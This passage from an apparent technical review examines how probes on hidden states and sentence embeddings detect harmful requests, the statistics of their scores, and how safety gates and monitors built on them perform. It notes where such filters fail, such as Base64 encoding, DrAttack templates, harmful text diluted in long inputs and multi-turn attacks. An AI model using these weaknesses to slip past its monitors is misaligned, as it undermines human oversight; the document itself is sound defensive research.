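Schwarz wrote criteria for pairs of requests that share a topic and a similar form. In each pair, one request is for help to cause harm and the other is for help with legitimate work. Language models drafted the pairs, and he reviewed and labelled each one by hand. The main set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs. He trained a difference-of-means readout on AdvBench and Alpaca, using hidden states from five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied it to the pairs without changing the readout.

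| Input to the classifier | AdvBench against safe XSTest | Twin-70, same classifier | Twin-70, after training on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Words | 0.976 | 0.535 | 0.955 |
| Strings of 3 to 5 characters | 0.987 | 0.567 | 0.954 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings | not tested | not tested | 0.908 |

The hidden-state result in the last column comes from three of the five models and uses trained classifiers instead of the difference of means.

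On the broad test, probes on hidden states score almost the same as classifiers that use only the words, so the near-perfect scores in the first column are little evidence that the probes detect more than vocabulary. On the matched pairs, both score much lower, but the hidden-state probes stay well above the word classifiers. The probes therefore learned something beyond vocabulary, although much less than 0.999 suggests.

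Three further sets with 380 pairs in total showed losses of 0.165 to 0.344 for the five models, so Twin-70 was not unusually hard.

### Why correctly ordered pairs do not give a good threshold

The harmful request scored higher than its own partner in 83% to 93% of the Twin-70 pairs. AUROC makes the probes look much worse because it also compares requests from different pairs. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner 8, while a harmful request about fraud scores 5 and its harmless partner 4. Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmless malware request outscores the harmful fraud request. One of the four comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request is therefore wrong, so AUROC is 0.75 and no threshold classifies all four requests correctly.

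A filter has to use a threshold because a real request doesn't come with a matched one to compare it with. Schwarz set a threshold for each model to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench prompts. At these thresholds, the filters caught at least 66 of the 70 harmful requests in Twin-70 but also blocked 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless ones. Even when he chose the threshold using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked) was 23% to 33%.

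Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same data as the difference of means, had the opposite problem. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression did rank requests better than the difference of means, with an AUROC of 0.799–0.893.

Broader training data and a better readout helped more. Schwarz collected 4,082 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories and used 3,008 of them to fit a difference of means that gives less weight to directions in which requests vary regardless of harmfulness. This readout reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on Twin-70 without training on any of the matched pairs. With thresholds set on separate requests from Schwarz's collection, it and a related readout caught 87% to 97% of the harmful Twin-70 requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other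 three sets, they caught 56% to 91% of the harmful requests.

The hidden states evidently contain most of the information needed to separate the pairs, but a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca doesn't learn to use it. Schwarz changed the training data, pooling and prompt format together, so his results don't show which change mattered most.

Matching did not remove the word cues either. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.955 on Twin-70 after training on other pairs from the set, so the harmful and harmless requests still use different words. For example, one request might use "deploy" where the other uses "analyse". Such words can be a legitimate part of the difference in meaning, or an artifact of the language model that wrote the pairs. When Schwarz had another model check his work, it agreed with 94% of the labels but only 72% of the judgments that the two requests had a similar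 form.

A matched test is therefore harder to pass by counting words if the classifier was trained on other data than if it was trained on the same kind of pair. Matched tests can also mislead in the other direction if the wording still correlates with the label, as in the test set that reversed Frias's results.

### Danger that no single word reveals

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, designed a test that word counting cannot solve. They study robots that take instructions from a language model. "Place a metal fork in the microwave" contains no alarming word, and the danger comes from the combination. This made-up example shows the principle:

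| | In the microwave | On top of a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Metal fork | Dangerous | Safe |
| Open cup of water | Safe | Dangerous |

A word-count classifier scores each instruction by adding a weight for its object to a weight for its place. The two dangerous instructions together contain each object and each place once, and so do the two safe ones, so the two pairs have the same total score. The classifier therefore cannot rank both dangerous instructions above both safe ones, whatever its weights.

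The PRISM probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of an instruction's last token. On an existing benchmark of 600 household tasks, half of them unsafe, it was 86.2% to 87.7% accurate. A classifier using word counts reached 79.8%, so most of PRISM's advantage over guessing could have come from vocabulary.

The researchers therefore built 10,000 instructions from 650 object-place combinations, balanced so that no object, place or sentence form was correlated with danger on its own. On these instructions, word counts had an AUROC of 0.497, and a probe on the token embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B, before any layer had processed them, had 0.500. At layer 25, PRISM reached 0.718 on combinations that had not appeared in training.

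To check that the probe wasn't exploiting the structure of the data, they repeated the test with labels that were balanced in the same way but had nothing to do with physics. The AUROC was 0.398. A score below 0.5 is plausible because of the balancing. If forks are mostly "dangerous" in the training combinations, they have to be mostly "safe" in the others, so a probe that had only learned to link forks with danger would tend to get those wrong.

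The 0.718 may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose layer 25 using the same pool of instructions. It is still the clearest sign in these studies that a linear probe can detect danger without relying on individual words. The paper presents this result in place of near-perfect scores from paired templates, which allowed shortcuts. PRISM's balanced accuracy was 67.1% on a sample of 2,000 instructions, compared with 53.8% to 57.7% for language models that judged the instructions directly. Unlike those models, the probe had trained on similar examples.

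The paper also argues that openly harmful instructions and physically dangerous ones have separate directions in the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the two kinds pointed 76 degrees apart, but probes for two random groups of the same unsafe tasks were already 60 degrees apart on average. Only the extra 16 degrees is evidence that the model represents the two kinds of danger differently.

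### What carries over to sentence encoders

The warnings about word cues apply to sentence embeddings at least as much as to hidden states. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in vocabulary and punctuation whichever model processes them, and many sentence encoders average their token vectors, so they resemble the word-counting formula. Even if a probe on such embeddings separates AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly, a word list could do the same.

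The encouraging results carry over less easily to sentence embeddings. PRISM's success depends on layers that compute what happens when someone puts a fork in a microwave. A language model may learn this from predicting text, while contrastive training mainly requires an encoder to recognise that two texts belong together. Ralev and colleagues approximate a text's embedding as the sum of the embeddings of its parts. If this held exactly, a linear probe would add one score for the fork and one for the microwave, and would perform at chance on this test. Real encoders deviate from the approximation, so probes on them might do better.

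Schwarz's matched pairs test a sentence encoder most directly. On Twin-70, the probe on all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings scored 0.908 and a classifier using word counts scored 0.955. Their 95% intervals overlap a little (0.872 to 0.944 and 0.925 to 0.981), but there is no sign that the embedding added anything to the words. Across all four sets of pairs, the MiniLM probe and the two text-only classifiers scored between 0.865 and 0.955. Each had trained on other pairs from the same set. Schwarz did not train a MiniLM probe on AdvBench and Alpaca and then test it on the pairs, which would be closer to how a company would use one.

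Other evidence on sentence embeddings is somewhat better. In Akinrele and Gowda's tests, a probe on frozen embeddings clearly beat a word-count classifier on prompts from new sources. But the harmful and harmless prompts differed in topic, so the probe may just have detected dangerous topics from words absent from the word-count classifier's training data. An encoder places "explosive" near "bomb", while a word-count classifier treats them as unrelated. This is useful for a filter, but it would not help distinguish a bomb-disposal expert from a bomb-maker.

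Because Kadadekar's answers are matched, the probe can't use the topic of the question as a shortcut. The MiniLM probe's AUROC of 0.733 on PKU-SafeRLHF is therefore better evidence of detecting harmfulness than a near-perfect score on AdvBench and Alpaca. The score could still come partly from words that are common in cautious answers, such as "illegal" or "consult". A word-count classifier trained on the same answers would show how much of the score such words could explain.

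## Why a score can fall to chance or below it

Low scores need as much checking as high ones. An AUROC of 0.49 may mean that the embeddings contain no information about the label, but a small test set, a score that measures the wrong thing or a mistake in the evaluation can produce the same number. Each explanation has a test that can support it or make it unlikely.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
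| The embeddings hold no usable information | Train several kinds of probe on a large sample, and check that a model reading the full text can predict the label |
| There are too few examples | Compute the sampling error, and see whether the score rises with more training data |
| The score has no fixed direction | Choose the sign or train a probe on separate labelled data, then test again |
| A surface cue reverses between training and test | Score the cue alone on both sets, then compare only texts that agree on it |
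| Cross-validation creates the result | Run the whole procedure on shuffled labels |

### How far luck can move an AUROC

If a score has nothing to do with the label, every order of the test examples is equally likely. With $n_+$ positives, $n_-$ negatives and no ties, the AUROC then averages 0.5 and has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+\,n_-}}$$

For 20 positives and 20 negatives, the standard error is $\sqrt{41/4800} \approx 0.092$. About 95% of scores with no predictive value fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5, so anything from 0.32 to 0.68 is compatible with chance. With 1,743 of each, as in Kadadekar's PKU-SafeRLHF test, the standard error is about 0.010 and the range shrinks to 0.48–0.52.

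The sampling error in an AUROC depends most on the size of the rarer class. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) tested whether a probe on the hidden states of a small language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, could tell when the model's answers were factually correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.505 with one penalty setting and 0.519 with another, and the paper takes this as confirmation that no real direction exists. But only 9 of the 193 test answers were correct, which gives a standard error of 0.099. With that error, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.65 would score 0.519 or less about one time in ten.

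As further evidence, the paper plots the hidden states along the two directions in which they vary most, and correct and wrong answers look thoroughly mixed. Such a plot can easily miss a property that accounts for a few percent of the variance, as sentiment does in sentence embeddings.

The formula assumes independent examples, but answers to the same prompt are not independent. Kadadekar therefore estimates his intervals by drawing whole prompts at random, each with all its answers, and recomputing the AUROC 500 times.

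Researchers can calculate beforehand how many examples they need. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) does this for comparisons between two probes, and gives the usual standard of at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To meet that standard for a single AUROC at the 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 130 test examples per class if the true value is 0.60, and roughly 520 if it is 0.55.

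### Too little training data

A large test set does not help a probe that had too few examples to learn from. Suppose embeddings have 384 independent coordinates with equal variance in each class, and the class means lie one standard deviation apart. The best linear probe then has an AUROC of 0.76. A difference of means from $n$ training examples per class points partly in a random direction, because every coordinate adds some estimation error, and its expected AUROC is roughly

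$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + 768/n}}\right)$$

This gives a score of 0.53 for ten examples per class, 0.59 for 100 and 0.70 for 1,000. Real embeddings vary unevenly, so the exact numbers would differ, but a near-chance score from a probe trained on ten examples per class doesn't show that the information is missing.

Training the probe on increasingly large samples tests this explanation. Naser Moghadasi's protocol for sentiment does this with 2, 5, 10, 50 and 100 labels per class, averaging over ten random draws at each size. If the score is still rising at the largest size, more labels would probably help.

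### Scores with no fixed direction

A score based on distance from the safe mean can rank unsafe responses above or below safe ones, because safe examples alone do not determine which lie closer to that mean. Principal components have a similar problem because their signs are arbitrary. Training gives a probe a direction, but that direction may have little to do with harmfulness in a different kind of data.

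*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in hidden states. A language model had to split biographies into separate claims. Each biography contained a wrong year, and the instruction allowed the model to correct mistakes from memory. Yen trained a probe on another dataset, in which a passage contradicts what the model remembers, and applied it to the claims. The AUROC was 0.22 at one layer and 0.18 at another, which the usual confidence intervals would place significantly below chance.

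Yen then scored the same claims along 1,000 random directions. One comparison was between 108 claims that restored the true year and 62 that copied the wrong one. The formula above gives a standard error of 0.046 for this comparison, so a score unrelated to the label should fall between 0.41 and 0.59. But at the last layer, the middle 95% of scores from random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. The earlier scores of 0.22 and 0.18 also fell within the random ranges for their layers.

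The two groups of claims probably lie far apart in the hidden states, so almost any direction separates them to some extent, and the direction's sign determines which group scores higher. The original probe's low scores therefore don't show that it had learned a meaningful reversed signal. They also didn't come from missing information, since probes that Yen trained directly on the claims reached 0.96 to 1.00.

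Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.22 into 0.78, but deciding to reverse it after looking at the test labels uses those labels for training. With 20 examples per class, choosing the better direction this way gives a useless score an average AUROC of about 0.57 instead of 0.5, and raises its chance of exceeding 0.65 from about 5% to about 10%.

Choosing a score's sign is a legitimate repair if the choice is made on separate labelled data and the AUROC is then measured on fresh examples. Even a sign chosen this way may not carry over to another dataset, as the safe-mean scores on Aegis and BeaverTails showed.

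### Cues that change sides

Suppose a probe has learned only whether a prompt contains an alarming word. If a share $p$ of the harmful test prompts and a share $q$ of the harmless ones contain such a word, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q)$$

If a probe relies on a cue that appears in 80% of harmful training prompts and 20% of harmless ones, it scores 0.80 on that data. In a test set of politely worded attacks and harmless questions about crime novels, the cue might appear in 30% of the attacks and 60% of the harmless questions, and the same probe would score 0.35. Word overlap in Frias's naive test set reversed a cosine score in this way, and a similar change may explain why the probes in *The Illusion of Intent* fell below 0.10 once their most predictive words were gone.

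A researcher can detect the reversal by scoring texts on the cue alone, which will give an AUROC above 0.5 on the training data and below 0.5 on the test data. The researcher can then compare harmful texts with harmless ones only where both contain the cue or both lack it. If the probe relies only on the cue, its AUROC in these comparisons will be about 0.5. A higher AUROC means the probe has also learned other features that distinguish harmful from harmless texts, which the reversed cue obscured in the overall score.

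Sometimes a direction tracks the wrong property. *Value Entanglement* (2026) built directions in frozen text embeddings by subtracting the embeddings of negative adjectives from those of positive ones. Positions along the moral direction correlated at 0.82 with human ratings of morality. Positions along the grammatical direction correlated at only 0.14 with ratings of grammaticality, but at 0.68 with ratings of morality. A probe trained on grammaticality ratings could still find information about grammar in the embeddings, so the 0.14 alone doesn't show that they contain little of it.

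### Cross-validation that gets every answer wrong

Small studies often use leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all examples except one, predicts that one, and repeats this for every example. Suppose a classifier ignores the embedding and predicts the majority label of its training data, and the dataset has ten harmful and ten harmless texts. When a harmful text is held out, the training data has nine harmful and ten harmless texts, so the classifier predicts "harmless". When a harmless text is held out, it predicts "harmful". Its accuracy is therefore 0%, although a classifier that ignores its input should get 50%. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* describes the same failure with 50 examples per class and traces it to earlier textbooks and papers by Kohavi and by Witten and colleagues.

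AUROC fails in the same way. A probe with a very heavy penalty has weights near zero, so it returns roughly the share of positives in its training data. That share is 9/19 (0.474) when a positive is held out and 10/19 (0.526) when a negative is held out. Every negative therefore scores higher than every positive, so the AUROC is 0.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured this effect on random features and labels. Logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.23, while random forests and nearest neighbours, whose predictions fall further from the training average, both averaged 0.48. Reversing the sign of the logistic regression's predictions would give an AUROC of 0.77, even though the data are random.

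Holding out more than one example reduces the bias but does not remove it. On datasets of 250 to 300 examples, a rule that only exploits the shift in class balance still averaged 0.55 when each fold left out 100 examples. Giving every training fold the same class balance removes the bias. When the classes are equal in size, holding out one example of each brings the average back to 0.50. For other class balances, Austin and colleagues remove one random training example with the opposite label to the held-out one.

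Across 49 real datasets, this correction raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets had an AUROC of 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, but none was below 0.4 after the correction. In published biomedical analyses the gains were small, for example from 0.818 to 0.824. The bias matters most when the signal is weak, so it could badly distort a small study of subtle harm labels. The bias also favours weak penalties when a researcher uses leave-one-out to choose settings.

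### Shuffled labels and grouped splits

A permutation test measures chance on the actual data. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire procedure, including any rescaling and choice of penalty, and records the AUROC. After $K$ shuffles, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one}}{K + 1}$$

If 12 of 1,000 shuffled results match or exceed the real one, $p$ is 13/1001, or about 0.013. A test that also detects reversed scores should count the shuffled results that are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one, in either direction, provided that the shuffled results centre on 0.5.

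Under leave-one-out cross-validation, scores on shuffled labels may not average 0.5. If they average 0.23, as scores on random data did for Austin and colleagues, a score of 0.45 on the real labels could be evidence of signal even though it is below 0.5. An average that far below 0.5 also shows a fault in the procedure, which the researcher should fix.

Comparing a probe with too few probes trained on shuffled labels can make a statistically significant result impossible. Yen used 100 shuffled-label probes, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01. Correcting for 21 layers raises that minimum to about 0.21, so no layer could have reached statistical significance. Yen rightly calls this comparison uninformative.

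Related examples also have to stay together, both when shuffling labels and when splitting the data into training and test sets. If the data consist of matched pairs, each shuffle should either swap or keep the two labels within a pair, which gives 1,024 possible assignments for ten pairs. Yen's probe had trained on pairs of nearly identical inputs with opposite labels. When a random split put one input in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe tended to give the test input its partner's label, and accuracy at one layer was 24.4%. Keeping both inputs in the same set raised it to 56%. Near-copies with the same label inflate the score if they are split between the two sets.

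Choosing settings on the test data inflates scores too. In simulations from *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, classifiers on pure noise scored at chance for every sample size when the test data played no part in developing them, but above chance when the validation method pooled training and test data. After its retracted pilot, *Verifiable but Not Predictable* chose the probe's penalty by cross-validation on the 5,062 training sentences alone. Varying the penalty over a hundredfold range around the chosen value changed the test correlation by less than 0.01, so the result did not depend on the exact penalty.

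### What a null result leaves open

Showing that a probe performs at chance requires a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude every AUROC far enough from 0.5 to matter; a non-significant result is not enough. Kadadekar requires the whole interval to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, which is impossible with fewer than about 256 test examples per class, even if the observed AUROC is exactly 0.5. Four of his twelve safe-mean results meet this criterion. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026), which examines a safety score computed from frozen image and text embeddings, had only three trained control policies for some comparisons. It calls those comparisons underpowered and does not claim equivalence.

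Even a precise null result applies only to the readout that produced it. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) used a frozen video encoder to try to find driving clips worth a human's attention. Their novelty score hid parts of a clip, predicted its embedding, and measured the cosine distance between the prediction and the actual embedding. The score's average precision was 0.29, compared with 0.24 for chance. A logistic regression on embeddings from the same encoder reached 0.50, so the embeddings contained information that the novelty score missed.

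Similarly, a null result from one trained probe doesn't show that the embedding lacks the information. A linear probe can miss a nonlinear pattern, and a small network may need more examples than the study had. The property may be easier to detect with another encoder, or with the same encoder given an instruction. If a model that reads the full text also fails, the labels may be inconsistent or depend on facts outside the text. Missing information becomes the likely explanation only when that model succeeds and several well-trained probes still fail on a large sample.

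### Good similarity scores beside poor harm scores

No published study appears to have set out to show that frozen embeddings can give good distance or rank features while prediction of harm or affect labels stays at or below chance. Naser Moghadasi's results for the sentence encoder Harrier-0.6B come closest. Its cosine similarities agree well with human ratings, and a probe on its embeddings predicts news topic far more accurately than always guessing the most common label. For offensiveness and hate speech, the probes score within a point or two of that baseline.

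A probe can tend to rank harmful texts above harmless ones and still have low accuracy, so these results also need an AUROC with its confidence interval. They also need a curve of performance against training-set size to show whether the probes had enough examples. LionGuard 2's classifier learned to detect several kinds of toxic post from another encoder's frozen embeddings, which is a reason to doubt that frozen embeddings generally lack information about harmfulness.

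Kadadekar's low scores are easier to explain. With all-mpnet-base-v2, ranking answers by similarity to the safe mean put the safe answer first in 40.9% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. The 95% interval of 38.6% to 43.2% excludes 50%, so luck is an unlikely cause. On Aegis, the AUROC of 0.358 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is nearly seven standard errors below 0.5. He used a fixed test set, which rules out the leave-one-out artefact, and removing test responses that also occurred in training changed no AUROC by more than 0.0036. Trained probes on the same embeddings scored 0.775 and 0.818, so the embeddings did contain information about harmfulness.

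That leaves the missing direction as the best explanation, although a surface cue such as style may affect whether harmful text scores higher or lower than safe text on a given dataset. The intervals were computed with the safe mean held fixed, so they don't show how much it would change with other training data. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the methods ranked in the same overall order on two more random splits.

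## What an embedding score can decide in a safety gate

Even if a score ranks most harmful texts above most harmless ones, a safety gate needs a threshold to turn it into a decision. The gate compares the score with the threshold, then allows the text, blocks it or escalates it to a person or a stronger model. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (2025) treats such a score as a substitute for an oracle that always identifies correctly whether a text is safe. No such oracle exists, so how well the gate works depends on whether the assumptions behind each of its steps hold.

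### From a text to a decision

*Reflex-Guard*, the filter for harmful prompts mentioned earlier, uses bge-small, a sentence encoder with 33 million parameters.

| Step | What happens in *Reflex-Guard* | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A program decodes passages in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits | The danger is visible in the text |
| Embedding | The encoder turns the prompt into 384 numbers | Pooling and truncation keep the relevant information |
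| Score | A classifier computes a number from 0 to 1 | New prompts resemble the training prompts |
| Threshold | The program compares the score with 0.25 | The error rates from testing also hold for live traffic |
| Action | The gate blocks the prompt or passes it on | The threshold reflects the costs of both kinds of error |

In one test, the gate caught all 100 Base64-encoded harmful prompts with its decoding step, but only 7% of them without it. It caught none of 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that hides a harmful request in a harmless-looking template, because they all scored far below 0.25.

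Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60. The paper claims this causes no false alarms, because no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027. But the same classifier's precision and recall imply that 5 to 6% of harmless prompts scored above 0.25, so one of these results must be wrong.

The score looks like a probability, but it depends on how common harmful prompts were in training. *Reflex-Guard* trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If its score $p$ is accurate for such a mixture, and a share $\pi$ of live traffic is harmful, the real probability $q$ follows from Bayes' rule:

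$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

When 1% of traffic is harmful, a prompt that scores 0.9 has only an 8% chance of being harmful. A prompt that scores 0.25 has about a 0.3% chance, so a blocking threshold of 0.25 makes sense only if letting a harmful prompt through is about 300 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.83.

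In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe monitors they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When choosing a threshold, they weigh the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because real attacks are rare. They give much less weight to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

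### When one request in a hundred is harmful

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive and 1% of them are harmful. A gate that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others gives these results:

| | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. For a harmful share $\pi$, a catch rate $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of correct alarms is

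$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

*Reflex-Guard* reports that logistic regression caught 94.7% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless ones, close to the rates in the example. About half of the prompts in its test were harmful, and 93.6% of the alarms were correct. If 1% of traffic were harmful, only 15% of the alarms would be correct at the same rates.

In the example, 16% of the gate's alarms are correct. Catching every harmful request would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1% of harmless requests would raise it to 91%. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, 2% of the original gate's alarms are correct.

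A sentence-embedding probe may also catch far fewer than 95% of attacks. In Akinrele and Gowda's test on new sources, a probe on frozen BGE embeddings caught 41% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. If about 1% of inputs were attacks, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. On Kadadekar's matched answers, a readout that accepted about 5% of unsafe responses accepted only 17% of safe ones.

AUROC doesn't show this problem, because it gives performance at a 50% false-alarm rate the same weight as performance at 1%. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, therefore compares detectors only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

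### Replacing the encoder

A probe's weights fit the coordinates of one encoder. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a change in those coordinates. They trained logistic regressions to detect toxic comments from news sites, using the last-token hidden states of two Qwen language models rather than sentence embeddings. To imitate a model update, they added random noise to the test vectors and scaled them back to length one.

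At a noise level of 0.02, AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance. The classifier's mean confidence (the probability it gave to its own answer) fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Random noise can push a score to the wrong side of the decision boundary without bringing it closer to the boundary, so someone who watches only mean confidence could easily miss the failure.

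The paper describes this noise as a turn of about 1 degree, but its formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate. In $d$ dimensions, the noise vector then has a length of about $0.02\sqrt{d}$ and is nearly at right angles to the original, so the angle $\theta$ satisfies

$$\tan\theta \approx 0.02\sqrt{d}$$

| Noise added to a vector of length one | Length of the noise | Angle |
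|---|---|---|
| 0.02 in total | 0.02 | 1° |
| 0.02 per coordinate, 384 dimensions | 0.39 | 21° |
| 0.02 per coordinate, 896 dimensions | 0.60 | 31° |

The smaller Qwen model has 896 dimensions, so noise of 0.02 turned its vectors by about 31 degrees. This noise is severe because a typical coordinate is only about 0.033 in size.

Other parts of the paper are hard to reconcile with its results. In one variant, Sahoo and colleagues added the same short vector to every embedding. This should shift all scores by nearly the same amount and barely change their order, yet AUROC reportedly fell to about chance too. They also estimate that the squared size of a typical score is 2.8 times the noise variance. If the scores are normally distributed, noise of that size would lower AUROC only from 0.85 to about 0.80.

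The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much a real update would hurt, and Sahoo and colleagues list the size of real drift among their open questions. The angle alone isn't enough to predict the effect either, since the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* kept working after a rotation of up to 35 degrees.

A frozen encoder's output stays the same until a team installs a new version, a provider updates a hosted one, or a programmer changes the pooling or the instruction placed before each text. If the new vectors differ in length from those the probe was trained on, the probe fails visibly. If the length is the same, the probe keeps producing scores, but they may be meaningless even if the new encoder is better, because separately trained encoders may store the same information in different coordinates.

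The team should therefore keep its labelled texts as well as their embeddings, so it can re-embed the texts, retrain the probe and choose a new threshold. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) points out that retraining a small classifier takes much less compute than retraining a transformer. Re-embedding *Reflex-Guard*'s 26,000 training prompts would take about 15 minutes at its speed of 35 milliseconds per prompt.

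### A harmful paragraph in a long text

A gate can also fail when the texts change, even if the encoder stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only short prompts and conversations. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attack requests, but 99.1% of those placed in or beside large amounts of computer code.

Averaging explains most of this. If a text has 100 harmful tokens and 9,900 harmless ones, the harmful tokens contribute 1% of the average. Sentence encoders that use mean pooling dilute harmful passages in the same way, even when the text fits within their length limit.

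In the Anthropic study of low-compute monitors, the probe applied to the average was also weaker than even the smallest separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues improved the probe by scoring every token, smoothing the scores over neighbouring tokens and taking the highest smoothed value. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe missed only 1.7% of the long attacks with this method, but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about security.

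Someone using a sentence encoder could split a long text into pieces, embed each one and take the highest score. But if each harmless piece has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless text of 100 pieces has a 63% chance of being flagged. The threshold for pieces must therefore be much stricter than the one for short texts.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that learn which tokens matter and then find the most suspicious short stretch of a prompt. On long prompts, their chosen probe missed 3.0% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts, but it missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation.

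### Sending suspicious texts to a stronger model

If an embedding score makes the final decision, every false alarm in the base-rate example becomes a wrong refusal. The guard that Frias audited also made the final decision, and it caught none of 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. False alarms do less harm if the score only selects texts for a stronger model to examine, because they then add some computation and delay instead of causing refusals.

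Suppose the gate from the example sends its 590 alarms to a second model, which catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The system then blocks about 90 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones, so about 95% of its refusals are correct. Real results would probably be worse, since harmless requests that the gate flags are likely to be hard for the second model too.

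The average cost per request is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second. If cost grows with the number of parameters, a 33-million-parameter encoder costs about 0.4% as much as an 8-billion-parameter guard model. With 5.9% of traffic escalated, the whole system costs about 6% as much as running the guard on everything.

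*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects, while that model writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores, never the probe's score alone, to decide whether to stop the answer.

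The system ran on real traffic for a month without intervening. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, close to the 5.9% in the example, but the complete system would have refused only 0.05%. Red-teamers, who were paid to attack the system, also looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The table compares the system with three earlier designs and gives compute relative to the oldest.

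| System | Compute | Traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier for the whole exchange. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker because it rests on one discovered jailbreak. The 95% interval for its rate of discovered jailbreaks extends to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the oldest system's 0.019. Its refusal rate is far below the 0.38% reported in an earlier publication, but slightly above the rates of the two systems in the middle rows.

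Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so their system allows a request if the probe's score is very low, blocks it if the score is very high, and sends the cases in between to Gemini. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini alone. But the error bars overlap, so the saving in cost is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

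If an attacker gets a harmful request past the probe, the stronger model never receives it, so the first stage also limits what the system can catch. Cunningham and colleagues raise this problem in the earlier study, where using a probe as the first stage cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of detection. But the attackers in that study's test data had targeted other systems and did not know about the probes.

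All of these first stages read hidden states from the model they protect. They add almost no compute, since the model produces those states anyway, and they can use what a large model has learned. A sentence encoder has to process the text separately and may retain less information about harm. If the BGE probe from Akinrele and Gowda's test were the first stage, with its threshold set at a 5% false-alarm rate, 59% of attacks from new sources would never reach the second stage.

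### Looking up similar past cases

Embeddings can also be used to find earlier decisions about similar texts. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way for posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that may stir up hostility between men and women. Its library holds 40,000 posts, each with a label and its own similarity threshold. A program finds the 16 cases closest to a new post, and each case counts as a vote for its label if the new post is similar enough to reach that case's threshold. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

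It is safer to review a post that matches no past case than to assume it is harmless, because a new kind of harm has no close precedent. When a post does have matches, a moderator can also check those cases and their recorded reasons, which isn't possible with only a score of 0.83.

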